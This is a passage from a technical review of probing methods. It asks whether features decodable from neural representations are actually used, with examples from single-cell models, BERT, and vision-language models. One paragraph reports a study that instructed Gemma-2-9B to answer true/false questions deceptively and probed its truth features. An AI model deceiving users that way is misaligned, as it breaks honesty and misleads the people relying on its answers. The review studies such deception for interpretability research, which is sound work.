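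| Cell type | Model | Probe | Best trained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligodendrocyte C | scGPT | 0.465 | 0.329 |
| Oligodendrocyte C | Geneformer | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Microglial cell (control) | scBERT | 0.634 | 0.719 |
| Microglial cell (control) | Geneformer | 0.844 | 0.860 |

The probe beat the best head on both difficult types in all three models. On phagocytes, its F1 ranged from 0.248 to 0.462, and it led by 8.3 points for scGPT. On the control, it led by 4.3 points for scGPT but trailed for the other two models.

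On the difficult types, the probe had high recall and low precision. If its recall on oligodendrocyte C in scGPT was 0.9, for example, its F1 of 0.465 implies a precision of about 0.31. The probe would then flag roughly 98 cells, including 31 of the 34 cells of that type. The 67 false positives would be only 0.5% of the test cells of other types. A probe that flagged every cell would have an F1 of 0.005. Even the lowest score is far above chance, so the representations carry information about both types.

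Precision is also low partly because class balancing gives the 34 cells as much total weight as the other 13,434, which pushes the boundary towards flagging too many cells. A stricter threshold might well raise the F1. A threshold-free measure, such as the area under the precision-recall curve that Dong and Zhong used to compare losses, would have suited the probe better.

### More cells, and cells from patients

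Dong and Zhong fitted and tested the probe entirely within the test set, using five-fold cross-validation. They divided the test cells into five parts with equal shares of each type, then fitted the probe to four parts and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been scored. Each fit used about 27 cells of oligodendrocyte C or 66 phagocytes, which is 9 and 22 times as many as the model was trained on. They state that this measures separability within the test set and not generalization from training to test. However, they disregard this limit when they compare the probe with the trained heads, which did have to generalize.

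The probe's training cells were also better suited to the task, because all of them, including those of other cell types, came from people with MS, like the cells it had to classify. The models most often mistook oligodendrocyte C for an excitatory neuron (75% to 89% of their errors on that type). Schirmer and colleagues found that stressed oligodendrocytes and stressed neurons in MS tissue switch on some of the same immune genes. The head had never trained on neurons from MS tissue, whereas the probe could learn the difference from thousands of test cells. Rosenfeld and colleagues' "cheating" classifier had the same kind of advantage.

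Cells from one patient fall on both sides of each split, which may also have let the probe recognize individual patients. Gagnon, Pi and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations of scRNA-seq Differential Gene Expression Analysis Based on Comprehensive Benchmarking*, reprocessed the same brain data and merged oligodendrocytes A, B and C into one type. They reported that specific donors had driven the subclusters, and that no clear subclusters remained after they corrected for differences between samples. Schirmer and colleagues had noted that no cluster came from a single sample, but a few patients could still have supplied most of a cluster. If they did, a probe could score well on oligodendrocyte C by learning what those patients' oligodendrocytes have in common.

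Dong and Zhong's control does not rule out that the probe led on the difficult types because it had extra labels. The control compares that lead with the probe's small or negative lead on microglial cells. Extra labels would produce the same pattern, because the models could already learn microglial cells from the training set with a suitable loss, and further examples helped less.

Comparing the probe with the best head also hides how much the probe gained on the control, microglial cells. The best heads belong to networks trained with various losses, while the probe always reads a network trained with cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the heads of scBERT and Geneformer had an F1 of 0 on microglial cells in every run, while the probes on those networks scored 0.634 and 0.844. Geneformer's probe therefore gained far more over the head of the same network on microglial cells than on oligodendrocyte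 C. Microglial cells are arguably the better case of unused signal, since class-balanced loss raised Geneformer's own F1 to between 0.84 and 0.87 with the same training cells. This is not decisive, because changing the loss also changed Geneformer's representation.

### The classifier or the geometry

Dong and Zhong give two inconsistent explanations for the failure on the two cell types. They argue that the probe result "localizes the bottleneck to classifier training" rather than to a collapse of the representation, and they connect this to work by Kang and colleagues on refitted heads. Elsewhere, they describe the same failure as "rooted in the embedding geometry itself, not a specific classifier head".

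Their evidence for the geometric explanation is that the two types lie among unrelated ones. In all three models, oligodendrocyte A and a mixed glial type account for 91% to 97% of the errors on phagocytes. For 72.5% of phagocytes, the nearest cell of any other type is an oligodendrocyte A. This does not show that phagocytes overlap with oligodendrocyte A, since even a perfectly isolated cluster has a nearest cell of another type. Phagocytes form a fairly tight cluster. The ratio of their spread to the spread between type centres is 0.17 to 0.32, compared with 1.19 to 1.79 for oligodendrocyte C.

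A linear classifier can also separate two types that lie close together. For example, two types might form long parallel strips of cells a short distance apart. Many cells would have their nearest neighbour in the other strip, and the strips' centres would nearly coincide, yet a straight line between them would separate the types perfectly. The probe therefore counts against the claim that no head could have done better. It is weaker evidence that the classifier's training was at fault, because training has to find that line. In a representation with hundreds of dimensions, three cells differ from all the others along many directions, and most of those differences will not recur in new cells.

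Changing the loss can change how much the three cells count, but it cannot add the information that 27 or 66 cells provide. So the probe's success does not show that a better loss would have found the same boundary. For such types, Dong and Zhong advise collecting more data or letting the model abstain, and the probe result supports this advice better than it supports either explanation. In effect, the probe was a test of collecting more data, and F1 rose when it used more labelled cells from patients with the representation fixed.

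Kang and colleagues' result is a poor precedent here because they refitted their heads to the same images that had trained the representation. The probe also only loosely matches scBERT's own head, which applies a convolution and further layers to the outputs for all the genes.

### A fairer test

The simplest fix is to fit the probe to the training cells, including the same three of each type, and test it on the MS cells. If it still beat the head, differences in the number and origin of the labels could not explain the gap. Fitting a probe to so few examples is feasible. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) fitted probes to language models with one to ten positive examples of spam or dishonesty. Using many negative examples, rather than only as many as the positives, raised the AUC of their best probes by about 0.05 on average.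 But spam is an easy concept for a large language model, so their success does not predict the result for phagocytes.

A failure of this probe would be harder to interpret, since the networks have already trained on the three cells and may represent them differently from new cells. Fine-tuning the models without the two types and showing the three cells only to the probe would avoid this problem. Researchers could also fit the probe to 3, 10 and 27 cells from patients in turn to measure how much of the gain comes from the number of cells alone.

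All the cells from one patient should go into the same fold. *Harnessing the Power of Single-Cell Large Language Models with Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* divided the same MS data by donor, with 13 donors for reference and 8 for testing, over five folds. The division is random, so patients and controls can appear in both the reference and test sets, which also reduces the shift from healthy to diseased tissue. The trained head and the probe could then learn from the same cells.

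Probing the models before fine-tuning would show what the task training added, as it did for Waterbirds and MultiNLI. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) fits linear probes for cell types, including seven types of brain cell, at different depths of such models.

Here the baseline should be a probe on the gene counts themselves. Schirmer and colleagues based their main clustering on 11 linear combinations of gene activity, so a linear probe on any representation that preserves those combinations should recover many of the labels. In *Prototype Guided Post-pretraining for Single-Cell Representation Learning* (Weerasekara, Darras and colleagues, 2026), logistic regression on the most variable genes had a macro-F1 of 0.704 on the MS data, compared with 0.701 for fine-tuned scGPT. If a probe on gene counts matched Dong and Zhong's probe with the same 27 or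 66 cells, the networks would only have preserved a signal already present in the data.

A shuffled-label control, a simple relative of the control tasks that researchers use to check probes, would measure how well a probe can score with meaningless labels. A demanding version would give the oligodendrocyte C label to other oligodendrocytes from the same patients instead, matching the number of real oligodendrocyte C cells in each patient. Shuffling labels across all the test cells would be too easy a control, because random labels that rare would give an F1 near zero. If the probe did nearly as well on the matched labels, its score would reflect which patient a cell came from rather than the cell's type.

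## Testing whether a decodable feature is used

With better controls, the single-cell probes could show that a model's representation separates two cell types, but showing that the model's own classifier responds to the difference requires evidence about the classifier's output. Most methods for getting that evidence come from work on language models.

### Decoding without use

Su and Zhang proved that decoding does not imply use with a classifier that takes the sign of one variable, Z, while a readout recovers another, independent variable, M. Formally, a classifier f uses M if, for some two values m₁ and m₂,

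P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)),

where O is the input. The notation do(M = m) means that someone sets M to m, as opposed to picking out inputs where M happens to equal m.

The proof doesn't require M and Z to be independent. Suppose they agree on 95% of inputs, as bird and background do in the Waterbirds training set. The output of f then agrees with M 95% of the time, so comparing outputs across inputs with different M would show a strong association between the output and M, even though f ignores M. Avoiding this error requires changing M while keeping Z fixed, or at least comparing inputs with the same Z.

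### Properties the task never required

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that cannot help with the task they are trained on. In one experiment, they trained networks on only the MultiNLI sentence pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense (69,652 of 392,702 training pairs), so tense could not distinguish an entailment from a contradiction. For comparison, they trained the same networks on samples of the same size from the full data, where tense varies. They then froze the networks and fitted a probe with 200 hidden units to predict the tense of other sentences.

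For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.9% accurate when the network was trained on varied tenses and 82.8% accurate when it was trained on the past tense alone. Guessing gives 50%. Results for subject number and object number were similar. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two accuracies were 63.8% and 63.1%.

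In a synthetic version, the task was to tell whether two strings begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted an irrelevant letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe still detected the c well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

Ravichander and colleagues showed that a property can be decodable without being useful. They did not directly test whether the network used tense, since they never changed the tense of a sentence and recorded the network's answer. Training a network only on past-tense sentences gives it no reason to respond to tense, but doesn't discourage it from doing so. Their sorting rule also agreed with the standard tense labels only 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences probably remained in the training set.

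### Arbitrary labels as a control

A probe may also succeed by learning the task from its own training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by fitting a second probe of the same kind to meaningless labels. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, a pretrained language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

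A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorize. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

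Later work questioned how to interpret the control score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language, because it gives each word the same tag everywhere, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.5% accuracy on a random-tag control for its own method. It argues that the probe may not be solely responsible for such a score, since the representation may also carry information that helps predict arbitrary labels.

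The method would need adapting for images because photographs, unlike words, don't recur in the test data. A probe fitted to a random label for each photograph would therefore score at chance on new ones, whatever its capacity. Bird species do recur, so one could give each species in Waterbirds an arbitrary label, fit the balanced probe to those labels, and test it on new photographs. High accuracy would mean that the representation identifies species well enough for a probe to recover almost any grouping of them, including waterbirds and landbirds. DFR could then succeed even if the network had no particular concept of a waterbird.

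Control tasks don't test use. Even a perfectly selective probe only reads the representation and leaves the network's own output out of account.

### Removing the feature

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting what a probe can read and measuring how the network's behavior changed. They fit a linear probe for a property and subtract from each representation its component along the probe's direction. For a single direction w of length 1,

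h′ = h − (w·h) w.

They then fit a new probe to the altered representations and remove its direction too, repeating until the latest probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common value. The rest of the network then runs on the altered representations.

"Amnesic Probing" tests whether BERT uses a feature to predict words by removing the directions that linear probes use to decode it. As a control, the same number of random directions are removed. In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%.

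| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
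| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can read phrase boundaries well from BERT's representation, but when Elazar and colleagues removed them, BERT predicted words just as accurately. The distribution over predicted words hardly changed, and changed no more than when they removed random directions. Removing part of speech or named entities did far more harm than removing random directions. Removing grammatical relations cut accuracy from 94% to 7%, but this is much weaker evidence that BERT uses them than the fall suggests. It involved removing 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones also leaves BERT almost nothing to predict from.

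The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the setting. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its pretraining, removing information about phrase ends had a small effect instead of none. It lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

Accuracy can also fail to show that a network uses a feature when another feature outweighs it. In the two-feature example, removing the core feature c from the head c + 2s, where s is the spurious feature, changes no predicted class, but the head's confidence on a majority example falls from 95% to 88%. Of Elazar and colleagues' two measures, accuracy and the change in the whole output distribution, only the second would detect this drop.

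### What else the removal destroys

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that removing a concept can also damage a classifier that never used it. When the concept is correlated with the task label, a probe for the concept tends to use the task's features as well, so removing the probe's direction removes part of those features. Kumar et al. prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough to predict it perfectly.

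For example, suppose the representation is (m, p), where the classifier takes the sign of m and ignores p, and the concept is the sign of p. The majority examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the minority examples are (−1, 3) and (1, −3). A probe for the concept could use p alone, but a maximum-margin probe also uses m. It has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and these are (½, ½). Their squares sum to 0.5, compared with 1 for p alone. The same preference for small weights makes probes sensitive to scaling.

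Removing this direction replaces m by (m − p)/2, which is 0 for every majority example. The classifier then has to guess on all of them, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had relied on the concept. Elazar and colleagues' two controls might not reveal the mistake. One removes a random direction, which would do little damage in a representation with many more dimensions. The other gives the later layers the concept's true value and retrains them to see whether performance returns. Here it would return completely, because (m − p)/2 plus the concept's value (+1 or −1) has the sign of the label in all four kinds of example.

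Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on classifiers trained on examples with only one value of the concept, so the concept could not help them predict the label. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, repeated removal reduced accuracy to chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero. On two Twitter datasets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%. They also built a text dataset with sentence length as the concept, so that they could edit the length and see whether the output changed. With 80% agreement between length and label, the altered classifier had come to depend on length by the time its accuracy dropped, and editing the length changed its predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal.

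The objection applies mainly to positive results, where removal lowers performance and the drop needs further explanation. If removal takes out too much and the network still performs as before, as with phrase boundaries in the first BERT experiment, then the removed information was not needed in that case.

Decorrelated data also help. The proof requires the task feature to predict the concept on the examples closest to the probe's boundary, and on MultiNLI the collapse did not occur when label and concept were uncorrelated. This suggests fitting the removal probe to group-balanced data, as DFR does. Equal group sizes may not be enough, though. In the small example, they would not change the maximum-margin probe, because the concept's signal is three times as strong in the minority. Balancing also does not make it safe to remove directions repeatedly, since on the synthetic text the classifier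 ended up guessing even without any correlation.

Researchers who can edit the input don't need a probe to test whether a feature is used. The grey backgrounds in Waterbirds are one such edit. But there is no clean way to change only the gender in a portrait, and an edited image may be unlike anything in the training set, which made the results with blacked-out digits in Dominoes hard to interpret.

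### The probe's direction and the head's weights

At the last layer, the head's weights can be compared directly with the probe's, but their similarity does not reliably show whether the head uses the feature. Suppose h = (c + n, n), where n is some unrelated quantity. The probe that reads c has weights (1, −1), since subtracting the second entry cancels n. A head with weights (0, 1) has a cosine of −0.71 with the probe, but its score is n, which does not depend on c. A head with weights (1, 1) is at right angles to the probe, but its score is c + 2n, which changes with c.

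The probe's weights describe how to read c from h, which includes cancelling other signals that overlap with it. Testing whether the network uses c requires knowing how h moves when c changes, which here is along (1, 0). For a linear head with weights w, a feature changes the score by w·v, where v is the change in h that the feature causes.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on sentiment data with an added shortcut. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, each sentence began with a speaker number that matched its label. A third experiment used word overlap in MultiNLI as the shortcut. At each layer, Singh fitted one probe for the label and one for the shortcut, then computed the absolute cosine similarity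 between their weights.

When 99% of training sentences carried the capitalization shortcut, Llama's accuracy on clean sentences was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the shortcut. The cosine in the deeper layers was high. The speaker-number shortcut was also easy to decode, but its cosine was close to zero (0.007 for Llama). Singh concludes that alignment, rather than decodability alone, signals harmful reliance.

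The second half of this claim is well supported, but the first is less so. When the shortcut was the speaker number, Llama's accuracy was still 30 points lower on clean sentences than on sentences with the shortcut. When it was word overlap, where the cosine was above 0.1, the gap was only 15 points. We would expect this from the head c + 2s, because its two features are at right angles, so the cosine between their probes is zero, but the spurious feature still decides every prediction. Singh also used the alignment as a training penalty, and reports that accuracy on clean or balanced data rose by exactly 10.0 points in all four runs on capitalization and word overlap. Each result comes from a single random seed, so these gains need replication.

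Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe detects with those that affect the model's output. They took a published probe for whether a statement is true and applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, gave them 16,384 features. They ranked these features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and then by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the answer.

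The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted sets of features from the activations. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%.

Features chosen for their gradient should affect the output, so the selection method partly explains the ordering. The 6% figure is more informative. Removing the features that the probe weights most heavily had a slightly larger effect in absolute terms than removing random ones, but it shifted the probe's own reading far more than removing the shared features did. The contrast between shared and probe-only features was also smaller when the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and tested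 them on the other (12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones).

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) proposes reversing the probe by fitting a regression that predicts the representation from known features, then leaving one feature out and measuring how much more of the variance goes unexplained. This puts features on a common scale, which probe accuracies don't. In a speech model, for instance, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these accuracies don't show which feature shapes the representation more.

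The method also handles correlated features, since dropping one while keeping the other shows what each adds. On Waterbirds, it could measure how much of the representation's variance the bird explains and how much the background explains. Shen and colleagues point out that the method is still observational, and a head may ignore a feature that accounts for most of the variance.

### Vision-language models

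Researchers now often study the gap between what a network encodes and what it outputs in vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model that writes the answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with direct readouts of their own encoders on tasks such as judging depth or matching points between images. The full models did far worse than the readouts and often performed close to chance.

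*Hidden in plain sight* tests three explanations. Visual information remained readable throughout the language model. Adding learned vectors to the prompt helped a little, with diminishing returns after one to five vectors. Fine-tuning the language model alone gave a larger improvement than fine-tuning the encoder or the connecting layer alone. The researchers conclude that the language model fails to use information that it receives.

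The size of this gap is uncertain. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) treats a similar readout, for matching across images, as an upper reference, because that readout leaves open how large the gap is when the readout gets exactly what the model gets. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also found that information for segmenting images builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply, so information that can be read from a middle layer may not reach the layers that produce the answer.

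Comparing a probe's accuracy with how often answers change can mislead in another way. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) fits probes to the image encoders of six models to tell altered images from unaltered ones. For every model, the probe's accuracy was 0.66 to 0.71 higher than the share of answers that changed. But a model can detect an alteration and rightly give the same answer. An answer can also stay the same while its probability shifts, as with the head c + 2s.

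In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked models which of two objects is closer to the camera. In photographs, the closer object usually sits lower in the image and often looks larger, so they rendered scenes in which these cues point to the wrong object. When vertical position was misleading, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 42.8% of the time, although a linear probe on the two objects' representations gave the correct order in 99.0% of cases. They fitted the probe to scenes in which neither cue predicted depth, which guards against the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified. On real photographs with a misleading vertical cue, replacing the image with plain grey lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.6% to 40.3%, so the probe was not relying only on the kinds of object.

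To test use, they strengthened the signal that the probe reads. Let v be the depth direction, with length 1, and d the difference between the average representations of objects A and B. The sign of v·d indicates which object the probe takes to be closer. They then added

+α sign(v·d) v to A and −α sign(v·d) v to B,

scaled to the typical size of the activations in that layer. No true depth labels are involved, so the edit can only amplify what the model already represents. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% with a misleading vertical cue and from 50.2% to 90.8% with a misleading size cue.

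This result is consistent with a signal that is used but outweighed, since amplifying the direction would have changed nothing if the later layers ignored it. It is weaker evidence about the unedited model, because the later layers are not linear and may respond to strong amplification in a way they do not respond to the ordinary signal. The effect also varied. Gemma-4-12B rose only from 34.0% to 37.6% with a misleading vertical cue, and in real photographs Qwen3-VL-8B gained 5.6 points with a misleading vertical cue and 1.4 with a misleading size cue.

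### Telling an ignored feature from an outweighed one

The two-feature example shows what each test can detect for minority groups. The table applies to clean features and a two-class task, with scores read as log-odds.

| Test | Head c + 2s (core outweighed) | Head s (core ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Minority accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a group-balanced probe | 100% | 100% |
| Predicted classes after removing c | Unchanged | Unchanged |
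| Confidence on majority examples after removing c | Falls from 95% to 88% | Unchanged at 73% |
| Accuracy after removing s | 100% | 50%, by guessing |
| Scores of the two classes when s = −1 | −1 and −3 | −1 and −1 |

Low worst-group accuracy with a good probe is therefore compatible with either head. Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score, the absolute value of 1 minus the ratio of the classifier's minority accuracy to that of a clean classifier. The score equals 1 for both heads, so it can't distinguish them either. It measures how much the spurious feature hurts accuracy, not how the head responds to the core feature.

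Several published experiments distinguish features a network uses from features that are only decodable. The test on grey backgrounds showed that the Waterbirds heads use the bird. Kang and colleagues recovered accuracy by rescaling weight vectors, and Menon and colleagues did so by moving the decision threshold, which shows that the old heads were already responding to the relevant features. When Chew and Wang replaced halves of Dominoes images, their ERM network responded strongly to the half that defines the label.

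The best evidence in this literature that a head can ignore its core feature comes from Shah and colleagues' test on images that each contain a digit and a vehicle, where the scores did not depend on the vehicle.

The test in the last row of the table needs no intervention or probe. It compares the original head's scores for the two classes among examples that share the same spurious feature. If the head ignores the core feature and everything correlated with it, the two sets of scores should look alike. Published accuracies are sometimes enough to make this comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM network on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, so it labelled at least 74.9% of waterbirds over land as waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 98.1%. If that average weights the groups as in training, where 73% of images are landbirds over land, the network labelled at most 2.6% of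 landbirds over land as waterbirds. Both groups have the same kind of background, so something about the birds must account for the difference.

A similar argument applies to the other common benchmarks. A head that followed only negation words on MultiNLI, or only gender on CelebA, would score 0% on its worst group, but Izmailov and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 67.5% and 44.0% for ERM with its own head. Those heads respond to the core feature or to something correlated with it, so "outweighed" describes the core feature better than "unused".

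The strongest candidate for a feature that a network learns in training but its head ignores is in the version of Dominoes where handwritten 7s and 9s are perfectly correlated with the top digit. The probe beat the digit-only baseline, although the original head failed completely on its worst group. Comparing that head's scores for 7s and 9s beneath the same top digit would show whether it ignores them or uses them but the top digit outweighs them.
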